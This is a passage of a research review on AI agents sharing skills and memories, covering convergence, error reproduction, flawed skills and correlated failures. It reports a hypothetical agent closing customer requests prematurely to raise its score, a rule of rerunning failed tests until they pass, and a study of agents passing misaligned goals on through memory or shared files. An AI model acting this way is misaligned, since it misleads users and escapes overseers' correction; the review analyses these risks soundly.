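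The surviving skills in the social groups had been revised about as many times as the solo ones, with averages of 3.5 against 3.7 for GPT-OSS and 5.6 against 5.7 for GLM. For 83% of GPT-OSS's final skills and 57% of GLM's in these groups, one agent had copied another's revision and an agent had then revised it again. The agents were building on each other's work, but from very few starting points.

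Lineages record only ancestry, and two skills with a common ancestor can end up quite different. Jha and colleagues did not measure how differently the five agents behaved. Still, the accuracy scores did not reveal that five independent lines of work had become one. A company that tracked only its agents' success rate would probably not notice such a change.

Suppose five coding agents each face unreliable tests. Working alone, one might rerun a failed test, another might read the error log, and a third might run the test in isolation to see if it still fails. If they copy each other as the GPT-OSS agents did, all five could end up with versions of the same method. Rerunning failed tests would be a strong candidate, because it quickly produces a passing test.

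### When agents copy, and whom

GLM was the model that improved sooner with access to peers, and its agents did most of their copying early. This suggested that a little early copying might be best. Jha and colleagues tested this by making every agent copy exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the experiment.

Spreading the copying out raised GLM's final accuracy by 2.42 ± 0.46 points compared with early copying and by 3.00 ± 1.13 points compared with no copying. GPT-OSS also did better with spread-out copying than with early copying, but the difference of 1.23 ± 1.28 points could easily be chance. Early copying may have done worse partly because agents had less time to work alone and find something worth sharing. Of the skills that GLM's agents copied early, 79% differed from the file that everyone started with, compared with 96% when the copying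 was spread out.

This is the study's most encouraging result for shared skills, though it compares groups after the same number of rounds, not after they have used the same number of tokens. It also suggests that a system that sends out every lesson overnight, or within minutes, may be sharing too soon.

The agents also chose poorly when deciding whom to copy. Both models mostly copied the peers at the top of the list. The order never changed, so the agents may have been responding to position or to something about those peers, but those peers did not have clearly better scores. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) similarly reports that agents that had to find out which peers were worth consulting often settled on a single one. When the peers had different information, this worked less well than choosing at random.

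Jha and colleagues also tested having a rule make the decision instead of the language model. One rule selected private revision or a particular peer based on past scores, and another selected at random. Both reached accuracy within about one point of agents that searched alone with OpenEvolve in full control, while using 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens. The score-based rule had no clear advantage over the random one. By the time it was applied, copying had spread the same few skills so widely that the peers' scores were almost identical. Designers can also limit which agents can copy from each other.

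### Variety within an agent and between agents

Sharing skills can give each agent more options while reducing the number of methods the group tries. Suppose ten agents each know a different way to handle a failed test. If they pool their knowledge, each agent can choose from ten methods. But they now all have the same list, and if they all prefer the method at the top, the group goes from using ten methods to using one.

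Much of the evidence that libraries broaden what agents can do concerns a single agent. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent started with five basic skills and wrote more as it worked. It had 41 after GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 235 after Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight broad academic fields. The new skills also covered a wider range of subjects. Sharing this library among a thousand agents would widen each agent's repertoire but give them all the same skills.

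An agent with a large library can also end up using only a few of its skills. *Skill1* (2026) presents a method for training an agent to choose, use and write skills. When the researchers removed the training signals for choosing and writing, the agent relied heavily on a few skills. With those signals, it used its skills more evenly and drew on a wider range of strategies, partly because the training penalized new skills that performed worse than similar existing ones.

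Stored memories can narrow a single agent's answers. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took users' preferences from real conversations and wrote 1,000 open-ended questions on related topics where the preference did not need to apply. For example, someone who liked to write one kind of program in Python might ask which language to use for something quite different. Six models answered each question ten times. Another model grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user, and Tan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy is high when the answers are spread evenly over many groups and zero when they all fall into one.

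Across five memory systems, the entropy of the answers was 34.1% lower on average than with no memory. For about 34% of the questions, all ten answers were effectively the same, compared with 6% without memory. Entropy hardly changed when the models instead received the user's full conversation history, so knowing the preference did not by itself narrow the answers much. The narrowing seems to come from how memory systems select and condense what they keep, and skill libraries also select and condense. Instructing the models to give diverse answers made little difference.

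Each of these memories belonged to one user, which limits what the result shows about groups. One user's memory might lead an agent to keep recommending Python, while another user's might lead a different agent to keep recommending Java. Private memories could therefore make each agent more predictable but make agents less like each other. A memory shared by all users would probably push the agents towards the same answers, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

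### Shared defaults and different strategies

Some kinds of similarity are harmless, such as programs using the same random seed, a number that makes a run repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

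Burtch then compared the programs within each contest by their literal text and by what they were trying to do. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially in variable names and in routines for loading and plotting data. The overall approaches and the choice of machine-learning algorithms stayed as varied as before. Contests with more signs of AI use did have somewhat more similar approaches by one of two measures, but the link was weaker than for the text.

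Burtch's explanation is that people state the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A contestant might specify the algorithm but not the random seed. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed. Burtch acknowledges that the boundary between stated and unstated choices may move when agents work alone, because they make more of the choices themselves. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug will describe the bug but is unlikely to say how many times to rerun a failed test. The rerun rule is therefore the kind of detail that became uniform on Kaggle, though it does much more damage than a favourite seed.

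Stronger evidence in favour of sharing comes from coding agents that rewrite their own software. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, built a system that keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. In each round it picks two of them as parents. Each parent reads both agents' records, including past changes and failed attempts, and then modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system ranks possible parents by

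score = performance × √novelty

where novelty is high if an agent solves different tasks from the most similar agents in the archive. An agent that does well in an unusual way can therefore beat a slightly better agent that resembles many others.

After producing a similar number of agents, this system solved 71.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a system whose branches never shared anything solved 56.7%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, they solved 88.3% and 68.3%. The two systems also chose parent agents differently, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. But pooling experience clearly did not stop these agents from improving. Unlike the agents that Jha and colleagues studied, they worked under a rule that rewarded difference, and the archive kept old designs available after newer ones outperformed them.

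A shared channel can also help agents divide up work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The group also used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two approaches found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

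These agents had a common task, so each had a reason to look where others had not. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could also communicate, but each was building its own project. Access to other agents' work may matter less than whether an agent gains anything by doing something different. A user who installs a popular skill usually just wants the task done and gains nothing by doing it differently.

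### Separating the store from the base model

An experiment on groups has to compare the same agents with and without a store, and measure how much they differ from one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) does the same for conversation, measuring how much more variety of opinion agents lose in a group than the same agents lose alone. Three ways of prompting agents to preserve their differences all helped a little, but mostly delayed the halving of variety by about one round. The table compares this study with the others.

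| Study | What agents could draw on | Comparison without it | Variety measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, conformity cases | No skill library; messages in some cases | No | Between agents, informally |
| He and colleagues | Neighbours' guesses | No | Between agents |
| Jha and colleagues | Peers' choices and skills | Yes, same model | Between agents |
| *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | Other agents' replies | Yes, same agents | Between agents |
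| Tan and colleagues | One user's memory | Yes, same model | Within an agent |
| Weng and colleagues | Records of a pair of agents | Partly, since parent selection also differed | Used to choose parents |
| Burtch | AI assistants, with no shared store | No, a comparison over time | Between people's programs |

Of these, only Jha and colleagues isolate the copying of written skills and also count what remains across the group. Their agents could choose whether to copy, and most of the time they chose something else. A company that pushes one library to every employee's agent removes that choice, which could make the agents converge faster. But those agents would also have different users and tasks, which could slow convergence, while Jha and colleagues gave all five of their agents the same training examples. Results from five agents on one benchmark are too little evidence to tell which effect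 would be larger among thousands of agents at work.

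## What happens when a stored procedure is flawed

By the time the rerun rule causes visible damage, agents may have followed it for weeks. Each of those runs left a record in which a test failed, the agent ran it again and the change went through. If someone then deletes the rule, the records remain, and the next model that searches them for lessons may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. It has four steps:

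1. An agent retrieves a stored lesson that contains a mistake.
2. The agent follows the lesson, so the mistake becomes part of the run.
3. The system stores a record of the run.
4. A model later draws a new lesson from that record, and the new lesson contains the old mistake.

The records can also look like stronger evidence than they are. If fifty agents all reran the test because they were following the rerun rule, their successful runs mostly show that agents follow rules, and don't amount to fifty separate reasons to keep this one.

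Wang and colleagues split the risk into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the records a model is reading include a run in which the agent had a flawed lesson in front of it. Let *α* be the chance that the model then writes a flawed lesson, and *η* the chance that the system admits that lesson to the store. Then

chance of admitting a flawed lesson from such records = qαη

Suppose q is 0.2 and the other two probabilities are 0.5. Each time the system writes a lesson, it has a 5% chance of admitting a flawed one. If it writes one lesson every night and the odds stay the same, the chance of admitting at least one flawed lesson in 30 nights is about 79%. A shared store could raise q greatly, since a popular lesson may appear in nearly every agent's records. If q were 1, the nightly chance would be 25%.

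### Keeping lessons or throwing them away

If stored lessons spread mistakes, agents might do better to keep only raw records and write new advice for each task. Wang and colleagues tested this on household chores in a text-based simulation, shopping on a simulated website, and elementary science experiments. Agents built on three base models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks each. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks.

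Agents that wrote fresh advice and then discarded it completed 59.9% of the new tasks on average. Agents that reused raw records completed 53.5%, and agents that stored and reused written lessons completed 49.0%. But these designs differed in several ways, including that the agents that discarded their advice could choose what kind to write based on what had worked before.

A narrower comparison varied only whether the system kept the advice after the task. The table also shows scores for agents with no memory of earlier tasks.

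| Base model and task | No memory | Advice kept | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Llama-4-Scout lost almost all the benefit of experience when it kept the advice. Qwen3-Coder-Next still gained a lot from memory when it kept the advice, but it gained more when it did not.

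Old advice could do this harm just by not fitting the new task, even if no errors were reproduced. To test whether errors do reproduce, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored lessons. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But the same lessons may keep coming up on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers do not report how many lessons were in each group, and they describe the link as an association. Keeping advice clearly hurt in these tests, but the evidence that errors reproduced is suggestive.

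### Why deleting the original is not enough

One common defence is to score the entries in a store and delete the worst. Wang and colleagues tried a method adapted from an earlier system called AutoRefine, which scores a skill by how often it appears in a run's prompt and how often those runs succeed:

score = (successes ÷ appearances) × log(1 + appearances)

Every two rounds, the method deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that have appeared at least three times. A skill for investigating failed tests might appear in 20 runs, of which 15 succeed, for a score of 2.28. The rerun rule might appear in 50 runs, of which 49 succeed, for a score of 3.85. The rerun rule is the worse procedure, but its higher score would protect it from deletion, and that score would keep rising as more agents used it.

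In the experiment, agents with AutoRefine did better than agents with ordinary stored lessons in only two of nine settings. AutoRefine also changed how agents retrieved and wrote skills, so the pruning may not explain this result.

Deleting a flawed skill may achieve little, even when someone identifies the right one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents kept turning their runs into new skills. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all, and required perfect knowledge of which skills those were.

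Removing descendants can also destroy a lot of good material. In LinEra, a system Lin and colleagues also cover, researchers deleted 1% of the turns in a set of conversations. This erased 73.0% of the memories when each memory summarized a whole session, but 3.8% when each drew on only four turns. A lesson based on a few records is much easier to withdraw than one based on many. SkillClaw's revisions would be hard to withdraw because each one draws on every session that used the skill.

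Copies outside the store are even harder to correct. If whoever wrote the rerun rule fixed it, most of the teams that had copied it would probably keep the old version, since few of the copies Seddik traced were updated when the original changed.

### When errors die out and when they take over

Errors do not always spread. An agent may ignore a false record and answer correctly from its own knowledge, and each correct answer it writes to the store makes false records a smaller share of the total. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens. In the study, an agent answers questions using records from a store, writes its answers back and never deletes anything.

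Whether a few errors grow or shrink depends on how readily the agent copies them. Suppose the agent reads *k* records chosen at random, and a small share *f* of the store is false. The chance of drawing a false record is about kf. Let *γ* be the chance that the agent repeats a false answer when one of its k records contains it. The next record is then false with probability of about kfγ. The false share grows if kfγ is greater than f, which means

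γ > 1/k

An agent that reads five records at a time will therefore clean up the store if it copies a lone false record less than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues used this threshold, which is 1/k for an agent that reads k records, to predict whether errors would grow or shrink. The prediction was right in 353 of 360 runs with real facts from Wikidata and in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts.

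Stores that began 90% false mostly ended up either largely correct or almost entirely false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs finished between those outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. The average result described just 8.2% of the runs. An engineer who looked only at average accuracy across many stores could easily miss that some had recovered while others were almost completely wrong.

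Agents copied less when they already knew the answer. When every record they read was false, they repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. This suggests that agents may be prone to copying errors in skills, since skills exist mainly to supply knowledge that a base model lacks.

More capable models did not solve the problem. Errors took over in 85% of the runs with frontier models, though Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, errors took over in all 20 runs.

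Some plausible remedies failed too. One was to admit a new record only if it was consistent with others. Because most existing records were false, this rule favoured false ones, and about 99% of the records in the stores ended up false with every model. SkillClaw has a milder version of this weakness, since its evolver treats a skill's current text as the source of truth. Labelling records by source made no difference unless the label was related to whether the record was true. Adding verified facts worked better, but when the researchers added them mattered more than how many. The direction of a run was usually settled within the first few steps.

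These results come from a simplified store. The agent drew records at random, while real systems usually rank them by similarity to the task. When the agent used a similarity ranking instead, the rate at which errors took over changed by 50 percentage points, so the rates above are not reliable estimates for deployed systems. The records were also facts rather than procedures, and only one agent wrote to each store.

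The rule against deletion also matters. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with work by Yang and colleagues on memories that replace old entries, where the share of errors stabilises. A library that overwrites each skill with a new version is closer to that case. But the session records behind the library may still pile up, and the next revision draws on them.

### A preference for long answers

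A store can also pass on a habit that would not count as an error. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) studied whether a bias in how one agent's work was scored could affect a second agent through memory. The first agent wrote four answers to each question, and a scorer that favoured longer answers chose which one to store. The second agent read from this store while answering new questions, and Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent using a store without the bias.

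On DeepSeek V4-Chat, the bias in the stored answers carried over to the agent's behaviour. The distance between the two agents' behaviour was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10), where zero means no difference. This measure compares distributions of scores, so it can't be converted into a number of extra words. The original bias was slight, with the biased store's answers averaging 298 words, compared with 290 in the unbiased store.

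Two newer models showed no effect. The distance was zero for DeepSeek V4-Pro over three repetitions and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu tested Claude only once. Newer models may give more weight to the question and less to retrieved examples, but Liu did not test this.

The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 11.45 for a second bias, a preference for answers that cite authorities. That figure comes from a single exploratory run. The effect was zero in all 15 controlled runs, and Liu does not count it as a confirmed finding. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that one bias passed through memory in one older model.

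Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the experiment with false records shows that newer models can still be vulnerable to flawed memories. The two tests required different kinds of judgment. A model can decide for itself how long an answer should be, but it may have nothing to check a false record against when the record concerns something it has never encountered.

Summarizing memories before storing them reduced the length effect on the susceptible model from 13.18 to 2.03, presumably because summaries are short. But it also raised the frequency of phrases such as "studies show" from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words. Lin and colleagues report that on a benchmark called PASB, agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less. An agent could overstate a cautious lesson in the same way, recording "rerunning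 sometimes helps with network errors" as "rerun failed tests until they pass".

### Relevant skills that cause failures

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, found that very few skill-related failures came from agents opening the wrong skill file. They looked for cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill but passed the same task with no skill or with a similar one. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they attributed 125 failures to a skill. The skill did not apply to the task in only two of these.

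In 86 of the 125, the skill was relevant but led the agent to omit a required part of the work or get it wrong. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent with the skill divided exports minus imports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so its answers were 100 times too small. In another task, the user wanted several configurable settings, including the choice of model. The skill's example included all of them except the choice of model, and the agent omitted that setting too. Agents often treated a skill's examples and defaults as if they were requirements of the task.

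Another 24 failures involved files in the wrong place, and 13 involved a mismatch between the software environment the agent set up and the one used for grading. Errors like these can be hard to spot because the work looks competent. A reviewer who glances at a well-formatted spreadsheet may not notice that every figure needs to be multiplied by 100.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which a skill did not cause failure but made the agent much less efficient. To be counted, a case had to show a rise in both token use and running time, with at least one more than doubling. In the largest group, with 67 cases, agents checked too much. They repeated tests, rebuilt software or worked through long checklists after the main job was done. The rerun rule has the opposite fault of too little checking, and a team that replaced it with a demand for exhaustive testing could end up with a different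 flawed skill.

The study was a search for failures, so its counts do not measure how often skills cause them. Each comparison also relied on single runs, so chance may explain some of the results. Because every agent used the same base model, the study could not show whether another model would have made the same mistake.

### Does the same flaw produce the same behaviour?

Correlated failure depends largely on how agents respond to a flawed skill. If every agent that loads the skill makes the same mistake, we can predict how many will fail by counting the agents that use it. The flaw matters less than it first appears if agents respond differently.

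*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It examined 488 skills from GitHub and found that 67.4% contained at least one inconsistency, such as instructions that describe a feature missing from the code. One skill for drawing charts required data in a fixed order, but its sample script never sorted it.

The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around a single flaw, and repaired each skill with as few changes as possible. Three models attempted every task three times with the flawed skill and three times with the repaired one, giving 441 pairs of runs. A program checked the results. The researchers counted a flaw as the cause of a failure only if the agent failed a relevant check with the flawed skill and passed it with the repaired one.

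| Outcome, out of 147 pairs per model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the flaw and failed | 44 (30%) | 35 (24%) | 18 (12%) |
| Agent hit the flaw but recovered | 40 (27%) | 33 (22%) | 82 (56%) |
| Agent failed the check with both versions | 40 (27%) | 43 (29%) | 20 (14%) |
| Flaw unused or without effect | 23 (16%) | 36 (24%) | 27 (18%) |

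The three models responded differently to the same flaw. Agents opened the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the difference came from what they did after reading it, not from whether they saw it. DeepSeek's model failed less often, but when following a flaw caused an agent to fail, the damage was similar for all three models, at 35 to 39 points out of 100.

Outcomes also depended on the type of flaw. Of the 97 failures, 41 came from instructions that described something the code did not do. In those cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because of the flaw half the time and DeepSeek's model 22% of the time. Agents did much better when the instructions and the code openly contradicted each other, recovering in 13 of 18 cases, because a visible conflict gives an agent a reason to investigate.

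The rerun rule gives an agent no such reason to reject it. Its three steps are consistent and following them produces a passing test, so the agent would not run into an error or a contradiction. A capable model might still reject the rule from general knowledge of software, but the recovery rates from this experiment probably overstate how often agents would recover from flaws of this kind.

The flawed skills were also useful. With no skill, the three models passed 53%, 50% and 69% of the checks. With the flawed skills they passed 74%, 71% and 87%, and with the repaired ones 88%, 79% and 89%. A company that compared a flawed skill with no skill would see a large improvement and keep the skill. In 28 of the pairs where both versions failed, however, the repaired skill made the result worse, by 38 points on average.

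Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to agents at work. Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the flaws and made the flawed part of the skill hard to avoid, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer failures. They also report how often each model failed but not whether the models failed on the same tasks, which determines the odds of many agents failing at once. A model that always fails on the same three tasks in ten has the same average failure rate as one that fails at random 30% of the time, so even a low rate can be consistent with agents failing on exactly the same tasks.

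The results also show why installation counts are a poor measure of correlated behaviour. Anthropic's installation count does not measure how many agents opened a skill, how many followed it or how many made the same mistake. In this experiment, almost every agent opened the flawed skill, but most runs did not end in a failure that the researchers could trace to the flaw. Download counts for malicious skills are a reason for concern because they indicate how many agents the skills might reach, but they do not show how many of those agents acted alike.

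### Strategies that serve a score, and goals that outlast an agent

Some flawed procedures survive because they do well on what the system measures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves, separates two tests that a proposed update should pass. The first estimates how useful the update is, and the second checks whether the system has evidence that the update is safe and permitted. A strategy can do well on the first and pass the second only because nobody thought to include the relevant safety requirement. The survey presents this as a possible way for agents to drift over time and does not claim that usefulness and safety generally conflict.

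For example, customer-service agents might be scored on how many requests they close. If one agent discovers that it can mark a request as solved before the customer has replied, its score goes up, and the system stores the trick as a lesson about closing requests promptly. Agents that adopt the lesson also score better, so each new record supports it. Customers who come back with the same problem appear as new requests, which gives the agents more to close. Validation would not catch the flaw if it used the same score.

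The strategy spreads because the score doesn't measure the harm it causes. Nobody in this example wants to mislead customers, and the agents need no hidden aim. The rerun rule spreads the same way, and both can spread even after the agent that wrote the lesson has stopped running.

An agent with a harmful goal could use the same channel more directly. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Das and colleagues, *Self-propagating misalignment in LLM agents*. The researchers gave agents misaligned goals or values through system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. The agents could write those goals into stored state for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the dedicated memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

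The researchers supplied the goals in this study, so it is not evidence that agents develop such goals by themselves. The survey gives no success rate for the transfer. The finding does show that a goal can outlast the agent that started with it and pass from one model to another as text. Replacing the first model would not remove the goal, and neither would clearing the official memory store if a copy remained in a project folder.

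More agents would read such a goal in a shared store, though whether they acted on it would still depend on the models, as it did with ordinary flaws. Das and colleagues' result also means that a company has more to inspect. Coding agents already share repositories, notes and configuration files, and any file that one agent can write and others later read can serve as a store, even if nobody set it up as one.

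## Why a procedure that helps each agent can harm the group

The rerun rule harms the people whose agents follow it, but a procedure can help every agent that adopts it and still leave the group worse off. The standard argument comes from research on hiring and concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared components.

### Two firms with one ranking

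Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value to an employer, which neither firm can see. The model makes these assumptions:

- Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking.
- The staff at both firms are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent.
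- The algorithm is more accurate than the staff but gives both firms the same list.
- The firms choose in random order. Each hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and that candidate accepts.

Total welfare is the combined true value of the two people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off when both use it than when neither does. Each firm will still prefer to use the algorithm, whatever its rival does.

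The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list, so a fresh opinion helps. Second, a less accurate rival must leave better candidates behind than a more accurate one would.

Write F for the average value of the first person hired and S for the second, with A for the algorithm and H for human staff. S(A,H), for example, is the value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its staff. The argument then runs as follows:

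1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm should use its own staff. This makes no difference when the firm chooses first, and when it chooses second, a fresh opinion beats the next name on its rival's list.
2. Now make the algorithm more accurate. A good enough algorithm will win the firm over, so at some point in between the firm is indifferent. At that point, F(A) + S(A,A) = F(H) + S(A,H).
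3. The left side is total welfare when both firms use the algorithm. If both used their staff, total welfare would be F(H) + S(H,H).
4. S(H,H) is larger than S(A,H), because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates. Both firms would therefore do better with their staff.
5. Make the algorithm very slightly better again. Each firm now strictly prefers it, but the improvement is too small to make up the loss.

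If the rival uses its staff, the more accurate algorithm is always the better choice, so both firms end up using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower because every driver takes it.

In this model, firms that share an algorithm lose information even though it works exactly as well as promised. A shared ranking gives them one opinion about the candidates instead of the two independent opinions they would get from separate staff rankings. This loss requires no outside shock, unlike the farming example often used to warn about monoculture, in which one disease can destroy a whole crop if the plants are all alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could go unnoticed for a long time, since nothing dramatic happens.

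The loss may also be small. In one example with three candidates, total welfare was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average gain fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The result depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that causes a loss. In another, called Plackett–Luce, a shared ranking affects outcomes only through its accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that a better shared tool can make everyone worse off, but not that this is common.

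### A skill that is right more often

A simpler, hypothetical example shows how a similar problem can arise without competition. Two agents work on the same problem. A shared skill gives the right answer 90% of the time, and each agent's own judgment gives it 80% of the time. If both agents use the skill, they make the same mistakes. Otherwise, their errors are independent.

| Agents using the skill | Average success rate | Both fail | At least one fails |
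|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 85% | 2% | 28% |
| Neither | 80% | 4% | 36% |

Without the skill, the probability that both agents fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If one uses it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If both use it, they fail together whenever the skill is wrong, which is 10% of the time.

Each agent does better with the skill, whatever the other does. If both users install it for that reason, joint failure becomes two and a half times as likely. A company that tracked only individual success rates would see them rise from 80% to 90% and conclude that the skill was working.

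Whether this matters depends on what the group needs. If two agents are looking for a security flaw or trying to repair the same fault, one success may be enough. The company should then care most about how often both fail, and it does best if only one agent uses the skill. If the agents instead write two halves of a program that needs both, the program fails if either agent does. Sharing the skill is then best, with a 10% chance of failure instead of 28% or 36%. Sharing is also best if the agents serve different customers and the company only wants to help as many as possible.

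Suppose five companies each have an agent that uses the same open-source library, which has an intermittent bug. The rerun rule saves each agent time. But if even one agent investigates the failure and reports it, the library's maintainers can fix the bug for everyone. If each agent has an independent 30% chance of investigating when left to its own judgment, the chance that none of them does is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five follow the rerun rule, none of them investigates.

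Real agents will not always make the same mistakes with a shared skill, since some recover from its flaws. Suppose each agent independently catches half of the skill's errors. If both agents use the skill, they fail together 2.5% of the time, compared with 4% if neither uses it and 1% if only one does.

### When everyone fails the same person

To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers need to measure how often several decision-makers fail on the same case. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of what they call outcome homogenization. For k decision-makers with failure rates f₁ to fₖ, it is

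H = (share of people whom all k decision-makers fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

The denominator is the rate of joint failure expected if the models failed independently. H is 1 when joint failures are as common as expected, and higher when they are more common. Suppose two models each misjudge two people out of four. If both misjudge Alice and Bob, half of the people get a wrong result from both models, where independence predicts a quarter, so H is 2. If the models misjudge different people, H is 0, even though each model is just as accurate as before.

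*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial speech recognition systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google on about 2,000 recorded commands. The systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), or 53 recordings. All three actually failed on 12.9%, or roughly 258 recordings, so H is about 4.9. Joint failures were also more common than they would be if failures were independent on the other ten datasets in the study, which covered speech, text and images.

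The ratio H can mislead if it is reported without the underlying failure rates, because when two agents always fail together, a more accurate skill produces a higher ratio. In the two-agent example, H rises from 1 to 10 when both adopt the skill. If the skill were wrong only 1% of the time, H would be 100, although both agents would fail far less often.

A high ratio may also arise simply because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and each agent fails on 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each agent fails on 50%. If two agents fail independently within each kind of task, each fails on 30% of tasks overall, so the formula predicts that both will fail on 9% of tasks. The true rate is 13%, because both agents tend to fail on the hard ones.

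In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between language models disappeared, and some of it reversed, when they allowed for the difficulty of each question. Toups and colleagues had deliberately left difficulty out, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. For example, they had no trouble labelling a sample of the photographs that all three emotion-recognition systems got wrong.

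Researchers testing a shared skill can largely avoid this dispute by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the skill. The hard tasks are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain any increase in joint failures with the skill.

### Do shared components cause shared failures?

In their 2022 study, Bommasani and colleagues also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that decision-makers who build their systems from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They first tested the effect of shared training data, using census, credit and law-school records to train sets of models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same population. Models trained on the same examples generally, but not always, had more failures in common, although the two approaches produced nearly identical accuracy.

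Results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others were trained from scratch. The models built on CLIP had fewer failures in common than the others, although the hypothesis predicts more. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

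The method of adaptation also affected how many failures the models shared. Models built by training only a small classifier on top of a fixed CLIP shared more failures than models built by adjusting all of CLIP. Tests with RoBERTa, a language model, gave a similar result. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as one that could change them all, so the number of shared parameters did not reliably predict the number of shared failures.

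Later studies have found more correlation between language models, even those from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But more accurate models also had more of their mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

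Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. That is an extreme comparison, since sensible employers should agree to some extent about who is qualified.

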